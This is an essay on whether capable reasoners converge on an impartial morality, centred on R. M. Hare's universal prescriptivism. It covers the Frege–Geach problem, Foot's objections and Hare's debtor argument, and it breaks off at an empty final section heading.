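# Whether capable reasoning converges on an impartial morality, and R. M. Hare's universal prescriptivism

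## What the claim of moral convergence says

Moral convergence occurs when different reasoners, from different starting points, arrive at the same moral principles. Several philosophers have thought that reasoners who remove their contradictions and learn more about the world will eventually settle on the same morality, and that this morality will be impartial, meaning that it gives no one's interests extra weight because of who that person is. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) gave the most detailed argument for a result of this kind, which he tried to derive from the logic of the word "ought".

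Stripped of anyone's particular version, the claim runs as follows.

1. A better reasoner finds and removes the contradictions among its judgments.
2. A better reasoner has a fuller model of the world, and a full model includes how things are for other people: what hurts them, what they want.
3. To favour oneself over others whose case is alike in every relevant way is either a contradiction or an arbitrary distinction, and a good reasoner gives up both.
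4. So good reasoners, wherever they begin, arrive at one impartial morality.
5. Having arrived at it, they act on it.

Steps 1 and 2 are fairly safe, partly because they establish so little. A skilled torturer knows very well how things are for his victim and still hurts him. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which combines a charge of contradiction with a charge of arbitrariness. Suppose a man judges that his sister does wrong when she reads his letters, thinks it fine to read hers, and can name no difference between the cases except that one of them is his own. If "wrong" implies a general rule, he has contradicted himself. Someone who holds that the interests of people born in March count double has not contradicted himself, because he can apply his rule to everybody, including himself if he was born in June. If he is making a mistake, it is drawing a line without a reason, and his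 critic then has to explain what a reason is. Hare pressed the charge of contradiction. Henry Sidgwick, Peter Singer and Derek Parfit relied more on the idea that we can see directly, by reason, that it doesn't matter whose interests are at stake.

The move to "one" morality in step 4 needs its own defence, because impartial people can disagree. For example, two impartial officials might share out a scarce drug differently, one giving it where it will save the most years of life and the other giving it to whoever is sickest. Step 5 adds a claim about motives, which Michael Smith has defended by arguing that fully rational agents would come to share the same desires.

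### Readings that come apart

Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three moral traditions pick out the same acts as right and wrong. The traditions are Kantian ethics, based on principles that everyone could rationally will; consequentialism, based on what would make things go best; and contractualism, based on principles that no one could reasonably reject. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, grants that the traditions agree on which acts are right but points out that they still disagree about why. A consequentialist thinks an act is right because of its results, while a Kantian thinks the same act is right because everyone could will the rule behind it.

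People can also agree on principles and still reach different verdicts. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought on whether future people will come to agree about what is good, describes two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. The essay also gives a reason to distrust existing agreement. People who think a good life consists in pleasure and people who think it consists in getting what one prefers both want good health, because it helps them achieve either goal. Once health and wealth were no longer scarce, each group would start building the life it thinks best, and the pleasure-seekers might end up with something like undifferentiated bliss, in which hardly any preferences are left to satisfy.

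The claim also varies in whom it covers. The widest version covers every rational agent, human or not. A version restricted to humans could be true even if the widest one is false. Suppose all people, after enough thought, came to condemn abandoning one's young. They might agree because they share an inheritance as animals that raise few offspring with great effort. An equally intelligent species that scatters thousands of eggs might reflect for just as long and find nothing to condemn. Forethought asks whether good reasoning would be enough for aliens and AI systems to reach agreement, or whether they would also need a starting point close to the human one.

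A still narrower claim covers only people who ask moral questions. A smuggler who wonders only what is profitable may reason faultlessly and never form a moral view, but he is not a counterexample to a claim about people who want to know what they ought to do. *Moral realism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the true morality as whatever people set on doing the most moral or altruistic thing would converge on under ideal reflection. Its writer thinks it almost certainly false, at least in the strongest form, that such a morality exists, even for this restricted group.

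People can come to believe that they have an obligation to give to charity and still give nothing. Internalists hold that judging an act wrong already involves some aversion to doing it, while externalists hold that a person can be fully convinced and still unmoved. Internalism seems to give the defender of convergence step 5 without further argument, but Forethought points out that people who foresee that a belief would require sacrifices may take care not to acquire it. The essay's best example is a man choosing how much to spend on his partner's birthday present. He suspects that after ages of reflection he could no longer justify putting his partner's interests before a stranger's, and he must decide whether to spend the money as that reflective self would recommend. Forethought suspects that many people would see such a self as alien and ignore its advice. That seems right, and it is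 a problem for step 5 because the advice is to be impartial. Conduct can also converge without belief. Many countries abolished the slave trade because Britain pressed them to, whatever their rulers thought of it.

Finally, people may agree for reasons that have nothing to do with moral truth. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They agree with their neighbours, but the pressure is no evidence that polygamy is wrong. Forethought raises the same doubt about the spread of liberal values. That spread might result from one contingent historical trend, the economic success of societies that hold such values, or a wish to trade in peace, and none of these causes has any obvious tie to moral truth. A moral claim can also be true without agreement,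 since if slavery is wrong, it was wrong even in centuries when almost everyone accepted it.

### Moral facts and the gap between "is" and "ought"

That last example assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral truths. Baumann uses a thin definition from Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, on which moral claims can be true or false and some of them are true. Many realists add that these truths hold whatever anyone thinks. Cognitivism is only the first of these claims, the view that moral judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false. Someone who thinks all moral beliefs are false is a cognitivist but not a realist. Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgments express attitudes or prescriptions and do not describe moral facts. For a non-cognitivist, "stealing is wrong" is more like "don't steal", or a groan of disapproval, than like "the door is shut".

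The lack of moral convergence is a standard argument against realism. If humans could discover moral facts, careful inquirers should be moving towards agreement on them, but they do not seem to be, and culture and evolution seem to explain people's moral beliefs better. Baumann allows that much moral disagreement does not harm realism, since people may be ignorant of ordinary facts, under some distorting influence, or talking past each other. Disagreement among those who have thought longest is more troubling, and Parfit wanted to remove it by showing that the three traditions converge. Baumann doubts that such convergence is enough. Philosophers of science have long discussed rival theories that fit exactly the same evidence, and some treat the possibility of such theories as a reason to doubt that science reaches the truth.

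David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, raised a different difficulty when he denied that anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is". The facts that these men have dysentery and that a day's labour will kill them don't imply anything about what to do until someone adds that one ought not to kill them, or at least "don't let them die". In Hume's tradition, facts also motivate people only if they already want something. This bears directly on step 2, because a wider model of the world, however sympathetic its detail, only adds more facts, and something else is needed to turn them into a morality.

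One candidate for the morality that capable reasoning might converge on is utilitarianism, which says that the right act is the one with the best total results for everyone affected, counting each person's good equally. Classical utilitarianism takes the good to be happiness, while preference utilitarianism, which Hare eventually adopted, takes it to be the satisfaction of preferences, weighted by their strength. If a dying man would rather hear a painful truth than a comforting lie, the classical view favors the lie and the preference view favors the truth, other things being equal. Forethought points out that even two people who both want the most happiness still have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it.

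Forethought's main argument against convergence is a dilemma. If realism is true, the correct morality may well strike most people as strange, and those who learn it may not care to follow it. If realism is false, nothing draws people with different starting points towards the same view, and removing inconsistencies and factual errors is not enough to do so. Present agreement is poor evidence that people would converge. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. The online essay *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* conjectures, more hopefully, that the outcomes might differ only in trivial details such as the colours of a flag, if empirical facts settle enough of philosophy and pressure to make good decisions stops any system from preserving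 its peculiar flaws. But this pressure favours whatever decides well on its own behalf, and it would take a further argument to show that this is an impartial morality.

Hare rejected the second half of the dilemma. He thought that there were no moral facts in any strong sense, but that anyone who seriously asks what he ought to do would still arrive at an impartial morality if he were consistent and informed.

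### Hare, the prison camp and the word "ought"

Hare came to moral philosophy with practical questions. In a broadcast discussion with Anthony Kenny for the Open University's *Moral Philosophy* (1972), he recalled the unemployment and poverty of the 1930s, and then the question of whether it is ever right to fight. He said these were pressing because one had to decide what to do. He saw how philosophy could help only after the war, when he realized that he had been asking what he ought to do without knowing what "ought" meant.

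Hare decided against pacifism, got round the result of a medical test so that he could serve overseas with the Royal Artillery, and was captured by the Japanese when Singapore fell in February 1942. Price's (2004) memoir *Richard Mervyn Hare* recounts that he looted a ledger from Changi jail, began a philosophical monograph in it, and carried it on his back during the long march up the River Kwai, where he and other captured officers worked for eight months on the railway from Siam into Burma. He finished the book just before his release, after three and a half years as a prisoner, and later dismissed it as mostly rubbish. He rarely spoke of what he had suffered, so any account of how it affected his ethics is partly inference. His pupil John Lucas thought it did affect them, because a prisoner in such a camp could not argue with his captors about moral principles and could only affirm them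 by an act of will.

After the war Hare taught at Balliol College, Oxford, for twenty years and then held the university's White's Chair of Moral Philosophy from 1966 to 1983. One of the two influences that formed his views was emotivism, a non-cognitivist theory associated with C. L. Stevenson's *Ethics and Language* (1944). It holds that people use moral language to express their feelings and to make others feel the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains, he kept the emotivists' broadly empiricist picture of the facts, which includes no moral facts, but rejected any account that reduced moral talk to emotional manipulation. He thought they had confused what a speaker does in saying something with what he brings about by saying it. For example, telling a friend to see a doctor is different from getting him to go, by frightening him if necessary.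 According to *Bibliography (Hare)*, an annotated list of his writings, he drew a similar line between advice, which one gives to a free and rational being, and non-rational persuasion, which works on the feelings.

The other influence was Kant. Hare learnt from H. J. Paton's lectures that imperatives are subject to reason, so that one can draw inferences from a command as one can from a statement. This gave him a place for argument in a morality without moral facts, which emotivism had trouble supplying. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) he treated moral judgments as prescriptions, which commit whoever sincerely accepts them to action, and as universalizable, so that a judgment about one case holds for every case like it. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he used these two features to construct an argument resembling the Golden Rule. *Moral Thinking* (1981) contains the full derivation of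 preference utilitarianism. Hare's theory is called universal prescriptivism.

Hare wanted this logic to leave the choice to the person making it. In *The Language of Morals*, he imagined a clairvoyant man who knows everything about the effects of each act open to him but has not yet formed any principles of conduct. Hare had no doubt that such a man could choose.

Price quotes a harder case from "Moral Objectivity", an earlier paper that Hare wrote in 1949–50 and never published. Hare imagines that he is the interpreter in a Japanese prison camp, trying to persuade the commander not to send sick people out to work on the railway. He asks the commander to visualise, in ordinary, natural detail, the situations that each alternative will bring about, so that the commander sees what he is choosing. He doesn't appeal to intuition or claim that the order has a special property of wrongness that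 the commander has overlooked. Once the commander has pictured the alternatives, the interpreter can only leave the decision to him. Hare writes that "in the end we all have to choose for ourselves."

The interpreter has given the commander everything step 2 requires, but he has no step 3 to offer. Nothing in the passage shows that a commander who understands all this and still gives the order has reasoned badly. Hare's later books contain an answer, but it applies only if the commander says that he *ought* to send the sick out. He then accepts a principle that would also send him out if he were one of them, and Hare doubted that many people could sincerely accept that. The commander can, however, give the order without making any moral claim, and Hare never ruled this out. He held that anyone can decline to make moral judgments, however rational and well informed they are, and that this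 is why no "is" entails an "ought". Hare therefore hoped for agreement only among people who use "ought" and mean it. He expected this agreement to show in what they did, because on his account no one can sincerely accept an "ought" and refuse the imperative that comes with it.

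## Moral judgments as prescriptions

Hare held that the link between "ought" and the imperative is part of what moral words mean. The link rests on the difference between telling someone that something is true and telling someone to do something. A mechanic who tells a customer that her brakes are worn is wrong if they turn out to be sound. But if he tells her not to drive the car and she drives it anyway, any fault lies in what she did, not in what he said. Hare counted commands, instructions and advice as ways of telling someone to do something, along with intentions, which he treated as imperatives that people address to themselves.

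For Hare, a statement has prescriptive meaning if it entails at least one imperative, with the help of purely factual statements if necessary. It has descriptive meaning to the extent that the factual conditions for applying it correctly define its meaning. "The brakes are worn" has only descriptive meaning. Moral statements have prescriptive meaning and may also have descriptive meaning. For example, "A ought to do X" entails "Let A do X". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who sincerely assents to such an "ought" must have an overriding desire that A do X, and if he is A himself and X seems practicable, the desire amounts to an intention.

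Hare thought that moral judgments and imperatives were distinct kinds of prescriptive language. Schroeder (2008) explains in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that Hare criticised earlier non-cognitivists for treating moral language as mere exclamation or command. Unlike plain commands, moral judgments need reasons. A sergeant can order "Do that!" for no reason. Eggers (2016), in *Nothing new in Ecumenia?*, cites Hare's late view that anyone who says "I ought to do that", by contrast, has to say it because of something about the act. These reasons supply the judgment's descriptive meaning. Calling a strawberry good commends it to people who are choosing strawberries, and if they all like them sweet, it also tells them that this one is sweet.

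### The missionary and the cannibals

In *The Language of Morals*, Hare describes a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and finds that one of their words corresponds to his "good". Both use the word to commend people, but the islanders commend people who are bold and take many scalps, while the missionary commends people who are gentle and take none. If "good" meant only the features that its users go by, each side would just be describing the people it commends, and both would be right. Since they plainly do disagree, Hare concluded that they share the commending and differ in the descriptive meaning. In *Prescriptivism*, Hare (1998) still held that the descriptive element varies between persons and cultures while the prescriptive element stays constant.

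The story also counts against naturalism, the view that moral words stand for natural properties such as being pleasant. G. E. Moore had argued in 1903 that people can always grant that a thing has some such property and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Hare thought Moore was right to reject naturalism, and he explained why by what people use the word "good" to do. If "a good man" simply meant "a man who takes scalps", the islanders could not use it to commend a man *for* taking scalps, because they would only be repeating that he took them.

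Julius Kovesi was suspicious of this kind of move. He thought that whenever an argument for the divide between facts and values failed, philosophers assumed there must be another. Moore's test is weak, because a person can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O even though it is. In *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, a defence of Hare's whole system, Elstein (2013) therefore allows that moral words may refer to ordinary properties. He argues that the naturalist still has to explain how they come to do so, and why moral concepts seem so closely tied to action. The missionary story is better than Moore's test because it doesn't depend on what speakers find obvious. A naturalist can reply that "good" has two meanings on the island and that the quarrel is really about what to do. But this reply concedes a good deal to Hare, who thought people use moral language to settle what to do.

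Emotivists could also explain the quarrel, as a clash of feelings. They had more trouble explaining moral reasoning, because one groan of disapproval does not contradict or follow from another, whereas the command "Shut the door" contradicts "Don't shut the door".

### Reasoning with imperatives

In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) broke a decision down into a principle and a statement of what one would be doing. Someone who accepts "Never say what is false", and sees that a certain remark would be false, concludes that he should not make it. He needs the principle as well as the fact because, by Hare's rule, no imperative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. Since "ought" entails an imperative, no "ought" judgment follows from such premises either. This gave a clear sense to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

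Hare still needed to say when one imperative follows from another. The simplest proposal, a "logic of satisfaction", is that one imperative entails another if nobody can satisfy the first without satisfying the second. "Shut the door and the window" then entails "Shut the door". But "Post the letter" also entails "Post the letter or burn it", because posting the letter satisfies both. Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, rejected this inference because its conclusion gives permission to burn the letter. Hare replied that listeners would normally infer such a permission, but that the original instruction, which still stands, cancels it. He could give a similar answer about "Light the fuse and step back three paces", which seems to entail "Light the fuse", though nobody would want to say only that to a man who forgets to step back.

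The logic of imperatives is harder when some of the premises are factual. "You are going to miss the train" cannot be true unless the command "Miss the train" is satisfied, so a logic based only on satisfaction would let us derive the command from the prediction. Hare's ban on deriving imperatives from facts blocks this inference, but he has to add the ban as a separate rule, so it needs support from elsewhere, such as the argument about the islanders.

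Foreseen side effects also pose a difficulty. A man who resolves to get drunk, knowing he will have a hangover, does not intend the hangover, yet "Let me have a hangover" follows by the logic of satisfaction. Hare could reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that a self-addressed imperative need not always express an intention. This reply preserves the logic but weakens its connection to conduct, because the theory was supposed to connect imperatives to action through intention.

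### Saying "ought" and not acting

A man may agree that he ought to visit his sick aunt on Sunday, yet stay at home and feel ashamed. He seems to have accepted the judgment but refused the imperative. Hare first replied that such a man may be psychologically unable to go, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense, meaning only that his family expects it of him. Hare returned to the problem in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and in a 1992 article, where he accepted that different things go wrong in different cases. Some people may even be divided in the way Plato described, with one part of the soul at odds with another, and may contradict themselves knowingly. Hare also liked to point out that Socrates and Aristotle faced much the same objection and were not simply mistaken.

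Inability and weakened senses of "ought" explain many real cases, but not the man who could have gone and meant what he said. If Hare insists that this man must have been unable or insincere because he didn't go, he preserves the link between judgment and action only by refusing to count anything as a counterexample. Plato's idea of a divided soul describes the man better, but accepting it means accepting that the part of him that makes the moral judgment may not be the part that decides what he does on Sunday.

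A non-cognitivist could avoid the problem by letting moral judgments express something weaker than an intention, such as a wish or an aspiration, which would fit the ashamed nephew well. Hare could not easily accept this, because his later argument depends on what a person is prepared to prescribe for cases in which he himself would suffer, and an aspiration commits a person to so little that he would have no need to be careful about it. The most plausible version of Hare's premise is probably that a sincere "ought" normally leads to action when nothing interferes. This version still leaves the nephew some motive to go, but it would have more difficulty accounting for someone who knew a moral truth and was not moved by it at all.

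### The Frege–Geach problem

In the 1960s Peter Geach and John Searle independently raised the objection that has troubled non-cognitivists most. Hare had said that to call something good is to commend it. But people also ask "Is this good?" and say "This is not good" or "If this is good, that is good", usually without commending anything. If "good" gets its meaning from commending, it seems to mean something else in these sentences. Geach, who traced his point to the logician Gottlob Frege, argued that it must mean the same in all of them, because otherwise "This is good" would not answer the question, contradict the denial, or, together with the conditional, imply "That is good".

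An argument adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the difficulty plain.

1. It is wrong of you to lie to me.
2. If it is wrong of you to lie to me, then it is wrong of me to lie to you.
3. So it is wrong of me to lie to you.

The conclusion obviously follows. The speaker condemns a lie in line 1 but condemns nothing in line 2, which even someone who saw no harm in lying could accept. If "wrong" has a different meaning in each line, the argument is no better than pointing at a Barclays branch and saying, "That's a bank; if that's a bank, it slopes down to a river; so it slopes down to a river."

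Hare replied in 1970 that everyone who studies meaning has a similar problem. "This is not green" is true under different conditions from "This is green", but nobody concludes that "green" has changed its meaning. The word "not" turns the truth conditions of "This is green" into those of "This is not green". Hare proposed that "not" and "if" work in the same way on speech acts. What people do by saying "This is not good" depends, by a fixed rule, on what they do by saying "This is good", and "good" makes the same contribution to both. Schroeder points out that this needs an amendment, since someone who says "This is not good" has not commended the thing at all. Hare has to say that a sentence's meaning depends on the act it is *suited* to perform. "Shut the door" is suited to giving a command even when an actor says it on stage.

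Hare explained "if" using Gilbert Ryle's idea that a conditional is an "inference ticket", which entitles its holder to pass from one statement to another. One example is "If you want to get drunk every evening, you should work in a bar", said as advice about means. Hare took the first clause to be a disguised imperative, worded with "you want to" because English grammar does not allow "If get drunk every evening". Anyone who accepts the ticket and also prescribes "Get drunk every evening" must then prescribe "Work in a bar". Merely learning that a man has this desire does not commit anyone to telling him to work there, and a friend who knew that he drank too much would tell him to keep away. Line 2 of the argument about lying is likewise a rule that commits anyone who condemns your lie to me to condemning mine to you, so there is no point in asking whether it is true.

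Hare later tried to explain how an imperative can occur inside an if-clause when nobody is issuing it. In a 1989 paper he distinguished two elements of a sentence like "Shut the door". The sign of mood, which he called the *tropic*, marks the sentence as an imperative. The sign of subscription, or *neustic*, shows that the speaker is using it to tell someone to do something. An if-clause keeps the sign of mood but loses the sign of subscription, so "wrong" can remain prescriptive in line 2 although the speaker is prescribing nothing.

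This answers Geach's charge that the word must change its meaning, but it does not fully explain why the conclusion follows. Schroeder remarks that a rule could turn every speech act into a promise to get married before July, but that such a rule would be useless as an account of "not". Non-cognitivists still have to find the right rule for each way of building a sentence, including tenses, "very" and "Mary believes that".

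Simon Blackburn's attempt shows how difficult this is. He held that "If stealing is wrong, then murder is wrong" expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, disapproving of stealing while not disapproving of murder. Anyone who accepts the conditional and condemns stealing but not murder therefore disapproves of his own combination of attitudes. Mark van Roojen objected that "It is wrong to disapprove of stealing and not disapprove of murder" would express the same attitude as the conditional, yet "Murder is wrong" does not follow from that sentence together with "Stealing is wrong". A person who accepted both sentences but not "Murder is wrong" would be failing to live up to his own standards, like someone who commits murder while thinking it wrong, but he would not be contradicting himself.

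In 2009 John Eriksson proposed that the descriptive half of Hare's theory already gave him what he needed. Suppose the speaker condemns your lie because it would betray his trust. Line 1 expresses his belief that your lie would be a betrayal of trust, and line 2 expresses his belief that if your lie would be one, so would his. It follows by ordinary logic that his lie would be a betrayal of trust. But that conclusion is only about trust, and the argument is supposed to end in a condemnation, so Eriksson brings in universalizability. The speaker cannot condemn your lie as a betrayal and excuse his own unless he finds a relevant difference between them, and the fact that one of the lies is his own does not count.

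He might still claim that his own lies are different because he has red hair. To rule this out, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy appeals to Hare's later Golden Rule argument, according to which the speaker could hardly accept a principle that allowed red-haired people to lie to him. But it seems odd for the validity of a three-line argument to depend on what the speaker is willing to tolerate.

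Eriksson's proposal also assumes that the speaker condemns the lie for a particular feature. Eggers cites studies by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues in which American students condemned unusual sexual behaviour and stuck to their verdict while admitting that they could not say why. Such a speaker may believe only that the act has *some* feature that makes it wrong, but stating that belief requires the word "wrong", which the theory was meant to explain. If he believes instead that some feature of the act causes his disapproval, Eggers argues that the inference fails, because he disapproves of the act itself and not of a feature that two acts might share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, two people can agree that nothing relevant distinguishes your lie from mine, and so accept the argument, even if neither can say what makes both lies wrong.

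In *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem* (2023), Bex-Priestley and Gamester object to theories like Eriksson's, on which moral sentences express both a belief and an attitude. Such theories have to allow that the belief may be true when the moral judgment is not. For example, a man who condemns lending at interest because his scripture forbids it may be right about his scripture and wrong about lending. So the logic of his beliefs about scripture does not guarantee the logic of his moral judgments. Elstein thinks non-cognitivists can solve the Frege–Geach problem, including the difficult case of "not", but philosophers still disagree more than fifty years after Hare's reply.

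The problem is especially serious for Hare because he hoped to get agreement by showing people that their moral judgments contradict one another. He cannot do this without explaining what makes two moral judgments contradictory. The three-line argument about lying is a small example of the reasoning he wanted people to do.

### Foot's hand-clasper

Philippa Foot objected that prescriptivism would let anything count as a moral principle. In a 1958 paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she called such views a "private enterprise theory of moral criteria". On these views, the speaker's attitude makes a judgment moral, whatever the judgment is about. A year later she imagined a man who holds that people have a duty to clasp their hands three times an hour, and who praises those who do it. His rule is general and he may follow it faithfully, but Foot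 thought it could not be a moral judgment unless some special background connected the clasping with human good or harm.

Foot compared moral approval with pride. A man who is proud because he thinks his pumpkin won a prize cannot intelligibly stay proud of it after learning that someone else's won. Nor can he be proud of laying one hand on the other, unless perhaps he is recovering from a stroke and the movement was difficult. If pride can have only certain objects, Foot saw no reason why the use of "good" should be less restricted. She also denied that someone can accept all the facts that others find decisive and still decline to make the evaluation. Prescriptivists held that someone could call a man "courageous" without praising him, even when he had defended his family against a fearsome attacker, by using the word in inverted commas. Hare used a similar device for someone who says "ought"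 but does not act accordingly.

A prescriptivist can reply that the hand-clasper is strange but his words make sense. Everyone can tell what he wants people to do and what would count as doing it. He baffles them because they know what people normally care about, and no rule of language is needed to explain their bafflement. Foot's examples show that a listener would want to hear more before taking the man seriously, but they don't clearly show that he would be misusing the word "duty" if he had nothing more to say.

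Even if Foot is right, her restriction does little to support the claim of convergence. It rules out pointless codes, but the islanders could probably satisfy it by saying that men who take scalps protect the tribe. They would still disagree with the missionary about whose good matters. Foot would also have to explain why a person who agrees that an act is harmful should refrain from it. In 1959 she argued that the virtues benefit whoever has them, but she later gave up this general claim.

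### Action without moral facts

Hare's premise provides the last step of the convergence argument, because capable reasoners who came to accept the same "ought" would act on it, apart from weakness of will. But to hold this premise, Hare gives up moral facts, and with them the simplest explanation of why reasoners should agree at all. Astronomers converge because they are looking at the same sky. The missionary and the islanders may know exactly the same things about scalps and the people who lose them and still disagree, and on Hare's view neither side has missed a further fact.

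Some philosophers think this is a small loss. Elstein takes from Hare the idea that realists are wrong to suppose that ethics can be objective only if moral properties really exist. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues from the realist side that realists who reduce normative properties to other properties can copy many of the expressivists' moves, and that the remaining difference is unimportant. But even if both are right, a non-cognitivist who expects convergence has to find its source in what people can consistently prescribe. An islander who sincerely tells everyone to take scalps, and takes them himself, fully meets the requirement of prescriptivity.

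## Universalizability and what it excludes

Hare's second premise, universalizability, is that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case with the same universal properties. He relied on it to make people face the consequences of their judgments. For example, an islander who tells everyone to take scalps has told his neighbours to take his scalp. A property is universal if people can describe it without referring to a particular individual. Having red hair, being a mother and owing money are universal properties, while being married to President Clinton is not. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare held that people contradict themselves if they judge two situations differently while admitting that the situations share all their universal properties.

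*Logic, Facts and Representation* (Rønnow-Rasmussen 1993) finds two conditions in Hare's writings for a universal principle. The principle must cover everything of some kind, so it starts with a word like "all" or "anyone", and any name in it must be replaceable by a description. "All John's sons went to Harrow School between 1932 and 1942" meets the first condition but fails the second, because it depends on names and dates. A name may stay if it follows a word such as "like". "Anyone exactly like Charles ought to help anyone exactly like Jim" is universal, because it picks out two kinds of people, to which Charles and Jim happen to belong.

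A principle can be universal without being very general. The wider the range of cases it covers, the more general it is. Gale, in *Hare's Error*, quotes Hare's example of a flat ban on killing people and a ban with exceptions for self-defence, adultery and judicial execution. The flat ban is more general, but both are equally universal. Someone who judges that Kim ought to visit his dying mother must judge the same of anyone exactly like Kim with a mother exactly like Kim's. They need not think that everybody ought to visit a dying mother, and may excuse Charlie, whose mother maltreated him all his life. Hare's premise is hard to reject because it allows such exceptions, but this also means that a person can satisfy it with a principle as narrow as they like.

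Hare first defended the premise by comparing moral words with descriptive ones. Someone who calls a thing red must call anything just like it red, or he is not following a rule for using the word. Don Locke objected that this proves very little about "good", since it tells us only that whatever is like this thing in being good is good. Hare's later defence used supervenience, the idea that a thing has its moral properties because of its other properties, so that two things cannot differ in goodness alone. He argued that if food is poisonous because it contains cyanide, some true universal statement must connect cyanide with poisoning. Likewise, if an act is wrong because it betrays a trust, some principle must connect betrayal with wrongness, although people choose their moral principles but not the effects of cyanide.

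Supervenience alone doesn't exclude names, because "Whatever benefits England is right" would also serve as a connecting principle. Hare acknowledged this in 1984 and treated the ban on names as a separate requirement. He supported the ban mostly by appealing to how people use "ought", and Rønnow-Rasmussen reasonably regards this as the weak spot in his account.

Kant's test is to act only on a maxim that one can also will to be a universal law. Some maxims fail this test, whereas Hare's premise condemns no act and rules out only certain combinations of judgments. Kant asks what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim, and concludes that if everyone made lying promises, nobody would believe a promise. Hare asks about a single similar case in which the person judging has a different role. A creditor might happily imagine a world where all creditors jail their debtors, and hesitate only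 when he imagines himself as a debtor.

### The debtor

Hare's best-known example, in *Freedom and Reason*, concerns three people. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to imprison debtors who don't pay. B wants to imprison A. Hare has no argument against B if he simply decides to do it, but he does if B asks whether he *ought* to.

1. B considers the judgment "I ought to put A in prison because he will not pay me what he owes."
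2. By universalizability, this commits B to the principle that anyone in his position ought to put his debtor in prison.
3. C is in the same position towards B as B is towards A, so C ought to put B in prison.
4. By prescriptivity, B must then accept the imperative "Let C put me in prison."
5. B cannot sincerely accept this, because he wants very much to stay out of prison.
6. So B cannot accept the judgment he started with.

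This is Hare's Golden Rule argument. He compared it with Karl Popper's account of science, in which scientists test a hypothesis by trying to show that one of its consequences is false. B tests a moral principle similarly, but he rejects it because he cannot prescribe one of its consequences. Hare denied that he had derived an "ought" from the fact that B dislikes prison. The dislike makes B unwilling to accept an imperative, so he cannot consistently accept the principle that entails it.

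B has to give up the claim that he ought to put A in prison, but it does not follow that he ought not to. Hare admitted that B can deny both claims and then have A locked up.

B could also evade the argument by changing what he means by "ought". Lemasters discusses Hare's treatment of two such changes in *Hare on Universalizability*. If B drops universalizability, he can say that he ought to jail A while denying that C ought to jail him, but Hare thinks he has then stopped claiming a moral justification. If B drops prescriptivity, he can agree that C ought to jail him and still hope that C won't, but then "I ought to jail A" gives him no guidance either.

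### A creditor who owes nothing

Suppose now that B has no debts. If fear of C was his only reason to spare A, that reason is gone. Hare thought the argument still applied, because the principle in line 2 contains no names and so covers an imaginary case in which B is the debtor. B must decide what he prescribes for that case. Hare asks what B says now, as himself, about a case in which someone would put him in prison. If Hare asked what B *would say* if he were the debtor, B could answer that the debtor's opinions are not his.

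J. L. Mackie, another Oxford philosopher, replied in a 1985 paper that a person could adopt a principle without names and apply it only to the actual world. Hare answered that such a person would be treating the actual world as a named individual. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks this misses the point, since someone could command "Let everyone paint all swans black" and have no view about swans in other possible worlds. He gives the better answer that an "ought", unlike a command, needs a reason. If B ought to jail A because A refuses to pay, the same reason would apply to B in any situation where B refused to pay.

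This brings the imaginary case into the argument, but it doesn't make B take it seriously. A man with no debts can easily say, "Yes, in that case, let them put me in prison." Hare saw this danger and suggested that B would be more likely to cling to a harsh principle if he were a debtor only in imagination. His remedy was to get B to imagine A's situation properly, which requires more than consistency.

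### Mackie's three stages

Mackie distinguished three stages of universalization in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Meilaender's *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me?* (1980) summarises them using the example of a strong man who favours ruthless competition.

The first stage rules out treating the mere difference between one person and another as morally relevant. An ascetic cannot say that he must forgo some indulgence but that he doesn't condemn it in others. The strong man can say that everyone should compete and the fittest should survive, because this principle names nobody.

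At the second stage, people must imagine themselves in the other person's place. The strong man has to ask whether he would want a weak man's life in such a world. He might still approve, because he values self-reliance and would rather fail by his own efforts than live on charity.

At the third stage, people must also imagine having the other person's preferences and ideals. The strong man can no longer appeal to his own love of self-reliance, because the weak man may not share it.

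Mackie thought that only the first stage could plausibly be a matter of logic, and he had doubts even about that. Hare can reply that people's wants are among their universal properties, so a case exactly like B's, with the roles reversed, is one in which B has A's wants as well as A's debts. This seems correct, but it settles only which case B must think about, not how much the wants he would have in that case should matter to him now. The strong man can describe a weak man's misery accurately, imagine feeling it himself, and still prescribe open competition for both of them without contradicting himself, though he may be callous.

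Mackie's doubts about the first stage also have some support. Alasdair MacIntyre thought that the demand to judge everyone by the same standard was a liberal political ideal which liberals had mistaken for part of the meaning of "moral". He observed that people may blame a man for moral inconsistency without finding what he says meaningless. Rønnow-Rasmussen adds that people sometimes use "ought" for reasons that refer essentially to themselves, as when someone asks what he ought to do considering only his own interests. Hare doubted that people really use the word this way, but he thought his theory could survive if they did. He thought it was enough that "ought" has a recognizable sense in which it is universalizable and prescriptive, since anyone who asks a question in that sense must follow its rules. This is a fair reply, since he hoped for agreement only among people who ask such questions.

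### Principles that fit only their author

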